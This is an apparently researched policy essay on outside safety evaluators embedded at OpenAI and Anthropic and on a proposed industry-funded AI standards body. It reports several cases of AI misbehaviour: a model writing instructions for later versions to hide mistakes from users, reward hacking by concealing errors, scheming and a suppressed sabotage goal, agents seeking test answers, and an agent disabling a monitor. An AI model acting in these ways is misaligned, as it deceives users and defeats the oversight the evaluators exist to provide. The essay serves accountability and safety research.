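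The claim about training shows most clearly why an evaluator needs to be inside the company. The evaluator has to find out whether reinforcement learning ever rewarded deception, since that would have encouraged it. OpenAI has already disclosed a case worth investigating. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, started to write instructions telling later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users.

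An evaluator would want to know what scores those attempts received. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 200 of 1,000 attempts at a coding task, and admits the error in 100 of those cases and hides it in the other 100. If the grader gives an average score of 0.3 when the model admits the error and 0.8 when it hides it, training will push the model towards hiding errors, whatever OpenAI intended. Finding even a few tasks like this would refute the claim.

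If hidden errors scored no better than admitted ones, the claim would have passed one check, and the evaluator would need another explanation for Sol's instructions. The same result across a large, varied sample of tasks chosen by the evaluator would be stronger support. The evaluator would also want to see that deception did not become more common from one checkpoint to the next. This would still fall short of proof, because nobody can read every attempt in a large training run, and the evaluator might miss the same well-hidden errors that the grader missed.

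This work requires much more than the finished model. Apollo's essay *We need 3rd party training run assessments* distinguishes three levels of access:

- Checkpoint evaluations let the outsider test checkpoints but not see the training data. They could show roughly when Sol picked up its habit, but not why.
- Data inspections add the training tasks and the model's recorded attempts at them. An evaluator who could also see the scores would be able to make the comparison above.
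- Process reviews cover the decisions that the developer made along the way, which it documents and shares. For Sol, the evaluator could ask whether OpenAI fixed a faulty grader or only trained the model to stop leaving instructions.

Checkpoints of the same model can differ a lot. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt gave it no particular goal, but there was no significant change when the prompt pushed a goal strongly. An evaluator with only one of the two versions couldn't have known where Anthropic's later training had reduced scheming.

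The process review matters because training can hide a problem without removing it. In their joint study, OpenAI and Apollo gave a model a secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Further training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts brought it back. Someone who tested only the final model, without those prompts, might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo much of the material it would need to test the training claim, with exceptions for some sensitive information. Other developers may be slower to agree. According to the essay, companies have little reason to give outsiders access to their training until those outsiders have a proven method, but outsiders can't develop one without that access. Apollo's solution is to start with limited access and gradually expand it.

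A more basic weakness is that the evaluator checks only what the developer has agreed to claim. For example, none of the four claims is that OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although checking this was one of the main jobs Amodei had in mind. thezvi makes the same complaint about all four outside groups OpenAI brought in. In principle, the fix would be easy. A company could claim that it paused every run its rules required it to pause, and an evaluator could check the logs.

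### METR's proposal for unreleased models

In October 2026, METR proposed a more open-ended assessment that would look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI has described the proposal as a broad survey of misalignment. The evaluator would not have to wait for the company to identify a risk and make a claim about it.

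METR wants to run its own experiments on unreleased models, with access to the company's code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That includes training code and the company's simulation tools. This is a better standard than the September pledges offered, because anyone can compare the evaluator's access with that of a particular kind of employee. It also addresses some of the worry about secrets, since an employee who studies misalignment doesn't necessarily need to see the company's sales plans or every detail of its next model.

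METR would also study incidents. Tom's Guide describes its approach as reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The aim is to find out whether an incident was a one-off or a sign of a wider problem. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, an evaluator could check whether earlier training had rewarded agents for searching for test answers. If it had, sealing the test environment would not remove that habit.

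The terms of access would strongly affect what METR could publish. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but had no editorial control. Afterwards, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. Without those standards, a company can let an evaluator reach its own conclusions but remove the evidence that others would need to find them convincing.

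Even a full assessment of this kind could not assure anyone that a model is safe. If METR caught an agent disabling a monitor, it would know that the agent could and sometimes did do so. If it found nothing, the agent might be harmless, but it might also have recognised the experiments, or the evidence might be in transcripts that nobody had read. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that we can learn much from test results about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. A board or a government could use METR's findings to decide that a model is too dangerous to keep running, but it should be much more careful about treating a lack of findings as permission to go ahead.

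Apollo's method is better for holding a company to what it has said, while METR's is better for finding problems the company never thought to mention. A developer serious about embedded evaluation would allow both. OpenAI has so far agreed to a version of METR's proposal narrowed to misbehaviour in a single large training run.

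## What the first embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may see and publish

METR, at Anthropic, is the only outside group at either company that has come close to the access Amodei and Altman promised in September. Every other evaluator works under narrower terms, and some need the company's permission to talk to an employee or publish a result.

### The negotiations over publication

The September promises left most details to contracts, and publication was one of the hardest to settle. Both companies sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared reports would leak trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said in mid-October that Anthropic had recently become more open.

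OpenAI had already set out principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One was that the company should get time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, such as the new ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring that METR and Redwood Research found. A delay is harder to justify if it has no fixed end, or if the finding, such as evidence that staff ignored an alert, needs no technical fix.

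Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired around the start of October, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these talks were needed, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer, as thezvi reports. Some negotiation is reasonable, because a one-line promise doesn't settle what happens when a draft report contains a trade secret, but that doesn't explain why the auditors had to bargain over access Altman had already offered.

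The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. It therefore makes sense for a company to insist on its own laptops and secure rooms. These measures protect information while the evaluators work, and a company can take them without controlling what the evaluators conclude.

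On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. This is close to the standard METR proposed in October for assessing unreleased models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer worried about a training run should therefore be able to tell METR without first asking a manager.

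METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

News reports differ on whether these categories restrict what METR can see or only what it can publish. CNA's early report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as grounds for redaction. Reuters' later report says they "will remain off limits".

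Whether METR is barred from seeing a model's architecture or only from publishing it could matter a great deal. Suppose Anthropic redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less. If METR could see the new design but not publish it, it could identify the cause and warn readers in general terms. If it could not see the design, it might notice that the monitors had become less useful but not know why.

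Anthropic removed some of the evidence from METR's November report on the company, but the report isn't a clean test of the new agreement. METR worked on it for 11 weeks, so the work must have started by late August, well before the agreement.

METR was also familiar with Anthropic before its team started working inside the company. It had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. This experience should help the team decide which records to ask for first.

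Six people is a small team for the job. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security specialists, and Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs was the most sceptical. He argued that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, so the team would spend most of its time keeping up and would leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

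Six people cannot review everything Anthropic does, as Krell rightly says, but an evaluator can be useful without reading every record. If METR can choose which records to open, and staff don't know in advance which ones it will choose, even a small sample gives staff a reason to keep honest records. For this to work, METR must be able to open files without requesting each one.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

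Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Evaluators in the third tier have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

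SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

In September, Anthropic announced that it was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Faculty's work would include evaluating models, deliberately trying to make them fail (adversarial testing) and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It is in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

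The first tier is much closer to the old practice of inviting outsiders for a limited test than to what Amodei described in September. If SecureBio found a serious mistake in the chapter, Anthropic could stop it from telling the public. Starting with narrow access lets a company build trust with a new evaluator, but Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to be agreeable.

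### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dismissals matter for embedded evaluation because outsiders depend heavily on employees willing to talk to them.

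Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

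Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter the three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

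OpenAI gives a very different account. In a statement on 9 October, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

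The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI gave no further details about what the researchers had done, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers' case rests largely on their own accounts of conversations with the company.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who works with METR now knows that the company fired METR's main contact over sensitive information, but not what he allegedly shared. The safest response is to share less, even of what the rules allow. Wang described the message to her former colleagues as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

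So far, the claim that OpenAI's staff have become more afraid to speak comes mainly from the three researchers, who are not neutral. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The evaluators may be able to provide better evidence, for example by reporting how many employees agreed to talk to them and whether those employees asked for a manager to be present.

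Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, at least not completely. On 22 October METR published the results of its attack on OpenAI's monitoring system, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each group has its own subject and terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for matters such as disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

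Apollo has one of the most detailed agreements. Its six evaluators will spend four months on the four claims about subversion described in the previous section. OpenAI will give them relevant code and training data, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. They can also send their own prompts to checkpoints.

The evaluators' access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it could be unfavourable, but without seeing a document, Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld it to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

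METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, so OpenAI cannot steer it towards the least troubling parts. But OpenAI chose the run, and problems elsewhere are out of scope. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

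Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

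OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, since these people will see valuable secrets. But a company could use it to exclude a well-qualified critic, and the public might never know. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

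Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence of their safety.

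The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; Anthropic encourages staff to talk | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
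| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, checkpoints, code and training records; employees whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redactions; limits on using what employees say |
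| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; possibly a second study, on monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI approves the team and the researchers it meets | Its own report, after redactions; no results on internal-only models |
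| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### What employees can tell evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo can speak, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is a serious weakness because an employee who wants to report something awkward would have to accept that the company will find out, and OpenAI had fired three people weeks earlier in a dispute that involved talking to outsiders.

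Apollo also cannot simply publish what employees tell it. It can use that information only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish the finding if the logs confirmed it. If the logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would need an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo had heard something it couldn't confirm, but perhaps not what it was.

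It is reasonable to check what employees say. The engineer might have misremembered, or might not have known that a second monitor was running, and an official confirmation is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. But the rule goes further than accuracy requires, because it lets the company under examination decide whether some of the evidence against it becomes public. Apollo could instead publish the remark, label it as unconfirmed and print OpenAI's response beside it, as a newspaper would.

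### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions of its work, an agreement that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's first report will cover what training rewards. The second will cover evaluations, internal deployment, and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Each will describe its methods, limits and any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

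Readers who see that OpenAI removed the evidence for a reassuring conclusion can give that conclusion less weight, but other researchers still can't check it.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This is a large gap, since the case for embedded evaluators rests heavily on what models do before release. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. Under the same rule, the public report on that attack would have had to omit whatever the investigators learned about that model.

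OpenAI may fear that results on an unreleased model would reveal its plans to competitors. It could address much of that concern by delaying publication or leaving out the model's name and scores, while still letting Transluce report that an internal model had deceived its testers.

Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them in full. Transluce first raises disputes over access or redactions with a contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve them, it can also go to the committee directly. The three fired researchers had addressed their October letter to the committee, among other groups.

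### How the terms compare with the promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the OpenAI agreements, argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo nevertheless accepted the narrower terms and described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

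Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, assessors may learn from formal documents what the company decided, but not who objected or what staff knew at the time. Interviews are also useful because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx put it.

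Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access and are not just hired to do a specific job. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that it sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate.

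Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

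Raila has a point about standards. Transluce will report its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, but the industry has not agreed on what an embedded evaluator should be able to see. But this lack of agreement doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic had no agreed standard either, and METR had published its proposal on interviews, redactions and access limits a month before OpenAI announced its agreements.

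ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord's loose requirement for an outside check. Altman's pledge was more demanding, and OpenAI has not met it. Anthropic has largely met its own pledge through its work with METR, though the limits on model architecture and the team's small size are shortcomings.

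OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. That information would be a substantial gain because it would let an outsider check whether OpenAI acts on its own tests.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had disclosed significant limits when it announced the pilot, so the report may describe the original terms rather than a new restriction. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo's four months cannot end before March if its team started after the announcement.

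## The case for a standards body paid for by the industry

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under terms that each company negotiated on its own, and none of them can stop a release. A standards body would put every frontier developer through the same tests, and a failed test could eventually keep a model off the market. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for the United States on 14 July 2026. Under his plan, the industry would provide most of the body's funding and the federal government would supervise it.

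### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of capability benchmarks and a threshold score for each. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether its developer was American or foreign and whether or not anyone could download it. Other models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would need no review.

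Developers would share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, with federal agencies and the US National Labs helping on national security. For models that act as agents, it would also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis expects the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace any that have become too easy for current models.

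Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a developer would have to pass them before it could deploy a frontier model in the US market. Hassabis sets no date for this and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough, which is a much bigger job than testing.

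In his essay, he says little about the board except that it should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. Winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, would sit alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

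### Support from rivals and the Treasury

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists an unusual group of supporters. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes anything resembling a licence but preferred this to direct government regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although Amodei wants a federal agency that could block models from the start.

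The supporters could agree fairly easily because the first phase would commit nobody to anything and each of them could imagine a different second phase. Google's corporate version, which Walker (2026) had introduced three weeks earlier in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, was milder than Hassabis's. It proposed an industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify voluntary audits.

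The Trump administration was working on something similar. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources did not specify which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

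Two months earlier, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", as quoted in The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). A private body would let the administration keep to that position. It would also give developers a known procedure, which they wanted after the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. However, TechCentral points out that the government could still use its export-control powers on a model that had passed every test.

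### How FINRA works

Hassabis and Bessent both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other securities for customers. It licenses the people who do this work, watches daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

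Brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, and their fees pay for it. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* gives FINRA's 2024 operating revenue as $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms. Fines brought in another $66 million.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how a private body can make rules that bind an industry. FINRA drafts rules, but they take effect only if the SEC approves them, because American courts don't allow a private group to make binding law by itself. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it seldom does. FINRA's staff enforce the rules, and a firm or broker that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

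In an AI version, a developer whose model failed a biological weapons test could challenge the result before the board, then the supervising agency, then a court. Hassabis doesn't say whether the model would stay off the market during the appeals. With releases from one company coming every few months, that could matter more to the developer than the final ruling.

His first phase also lacks mandatory membership, which gives FINRA most of its power. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's decisions can't resign and keep trading, but an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could stop submitting its models.

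### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA does bar people from the securities industry. In *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, Tierney (2024) analysed records of barred brokers and found that FINRA prioritised cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors.

Its record with investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling securities, looks much weaker. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, read every disciplinary case that FINRA brought from 2008 to 2013. He found that it had sanctioned only 18 bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities, as Tech Trenches recounts. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2014) concluded that the system was failing but favored keeping and improving it, because an industry body can write more detailed rules than the alternatives allow.

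Morrison and Wilhelm (2015), in *Response*, called his conclusions "contestable". A low count could mean that bankers rarely broke the rules, that clients with expensive lawyers dealt with misconduct themselves, or that FINRA wasn't looking, and the count alone doesn't show which. But it is a worrying precedent for AI, because a banker's advice on a merger and a decision about how to train a model are both confidential and hard for an outsider to judge, so misconduct in either is much harder to recognise than theft from a customer's account.

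Kahn reports more recent complaints about FINRA. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, searched public records and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. A frontier developer could pay a fine of that size even more easily, so an AI body would need the power to delay a release.

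The SEC was supposed to catch failures like these through its supervision. After the financial crisis, Congress ordered a study of the arrangement, and the Boston Consulting Group found that the SEC had no consistent set of measures for judging FINRA, according to Financial Advisor. FINRA also has critics on the right. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton, 2017) describes it as largely unaccountable to either the industry or the public.

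### Pay, speed and distance from politics

The best reason to let the industry pay is that the government pays so little. The Commerce Department's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Thomas puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million, so ten of them would use up the centre's whole budget. FINRA collects nearly a hundred times that budget from its members.

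Thomas also expects an industry body to write better rules, and to do it faster, because its members know how the technology works. If the body did nothing about a problem, the supervising agency could set a deadline and then impose its own rule. The companies would usually like that rule less, so they would have a reason to act even without goodwill.

Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay, funding and procedure. Thomas accepts this but points out that Congress never has, whereas it has repeatedly set up supervised private bodies, for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. This is a practical argument about what American politicians will agree to, so it would be much weaker in Britain, where a government institute already hires specialists to test frontier models.

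A private board might also be more stable than an agency. Kahn reports that the director of the government's testing centre resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. Thomas notes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. They couldn't dismiss the members of a private board, though they could still put pressure on it through the supervising agency, which would approve its rules and budget.

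The body would not need a new appropriation every year, but Thomas thinks Congress would still have to pass a statute to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and exempt rivals from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. He suggests that, until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version, and federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that met its standards.

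### Who writes the tests and who can walk away

Under Hassabis's plan, the companies would help develop the first tests. The body would "eventually" learn to write its own held-out tests, whose questions the developers have never seen. Tech Trenches objects that this lets the companies shape the tests they will take, and that the plan sets no date for the independent ones.

Some consultation is hard to avoid, because the people who know most about how a new model might fail usually work for its developer. But they could advise on which dangers to look for without seeing the questions. The plan also doesn't require the body to wait before keeping questions secret, so the body could hire outside specialists to write some from the beginning.

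The companies can also influence a standards body through its funding. If it depends on a handful of developers for money, it can't easily risk angering one of them. Thomas would therefore charge the firms that supply computing power, at a rate between a minimum and a maximum set by law. Those firms would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fee.

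Kahn's critic Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs research at the nonprofit LawZero, is worried about the voluntary phase. He understands the practical case for starting this way but wants a precise plan for making the system mandatory, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

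They are right to want a date for making the tests compulsory. Without one, a company that expected to fail could keep arguing that the tests were not yet robust, and it would always have some evidence because tests of AI are immature. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is a reminder that companies may drop promises that become expensive to keep. A law could instead make the tests compulsory on a fixed day unless the supervising agency found a specific fault in them.

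Smaller developers have a different complaint, that a company the size of Google already has the lawyers and technical staff to get through a review. Axios reports fears that the rules could entrench such companies. Thomas replies that taking part costs very little compared with training a frontier model. That is a good answer for companies that train one from scratch, but a weaker one for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American developers would have to wait for approval to release these models, while a foreign developer could publish one abroad and nobody could recall it. Thomas would limit the damage by barring American companies from offering open-weight models that had not passed testing.

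### What a 30-day check would miss

For outside testers, a month with a finished model would be a big improvement on the few days they had with Astra. But Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a developer that handed over its model a week before release would still be following the plan.

The timing of the check is a more serious problem. A review that starts when a developer is preparing to sell a model would come too late to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, and it would never cover a model the developer kept for its own use. This gap is odd in Hassabis's plan, because he told Axios that he expects danger from the major companies' more powerful future models.

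It isn't a flaw in the idea of a standards body, though. In Thomas's version, a model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could use it, even internally, and enforcement staff would audit how the developer chose the data, trained the model and monitored it after release. Some of Hassabis's supporters might not have praised this version, because it would be far more intrusive than the one they praised in July.

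### The design choices that would decide its value

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, accept that a body like FINRA could work. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They think these choices will determine whether anyone trusts it:

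- **Money:** No AI company should pay for writing the safety standards. Companies would fund shared testing tools, and outside institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations.
- **Access:** Each company would commit its funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.
- **Secrecy:** The body would settle in advance which results the public sees, which go only to the developer and which the government classifies.
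- **Staff:** Evaluators would have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job doesn't become a stepping stone to an AI company.
- **Certification:** The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and would admit that its early findings are provisional.
- **Representation:** Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats, and the body would protect funding for tests of effects on privacy and other rights.

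The access agreement would do the most to repair Hassabis's plan, because it would let testers see models before anyone decided to release them. It would also make the body a prime target for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, because the body would have early access to every leading developer's models.

Their rule on money is harder to follow, because they don't say who would supply the "neutral, non-industry money" for the standards. If Congress did, writing the standards would depend on the annual budgets that industry funding was meant to avoid. But writing standards costs much less than testing models at scale, so a foundation or a modest public grant might be enough. They also doubt that an independent majority on the board is enough protection, because its public members' interests can change.

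### Where the plan stands

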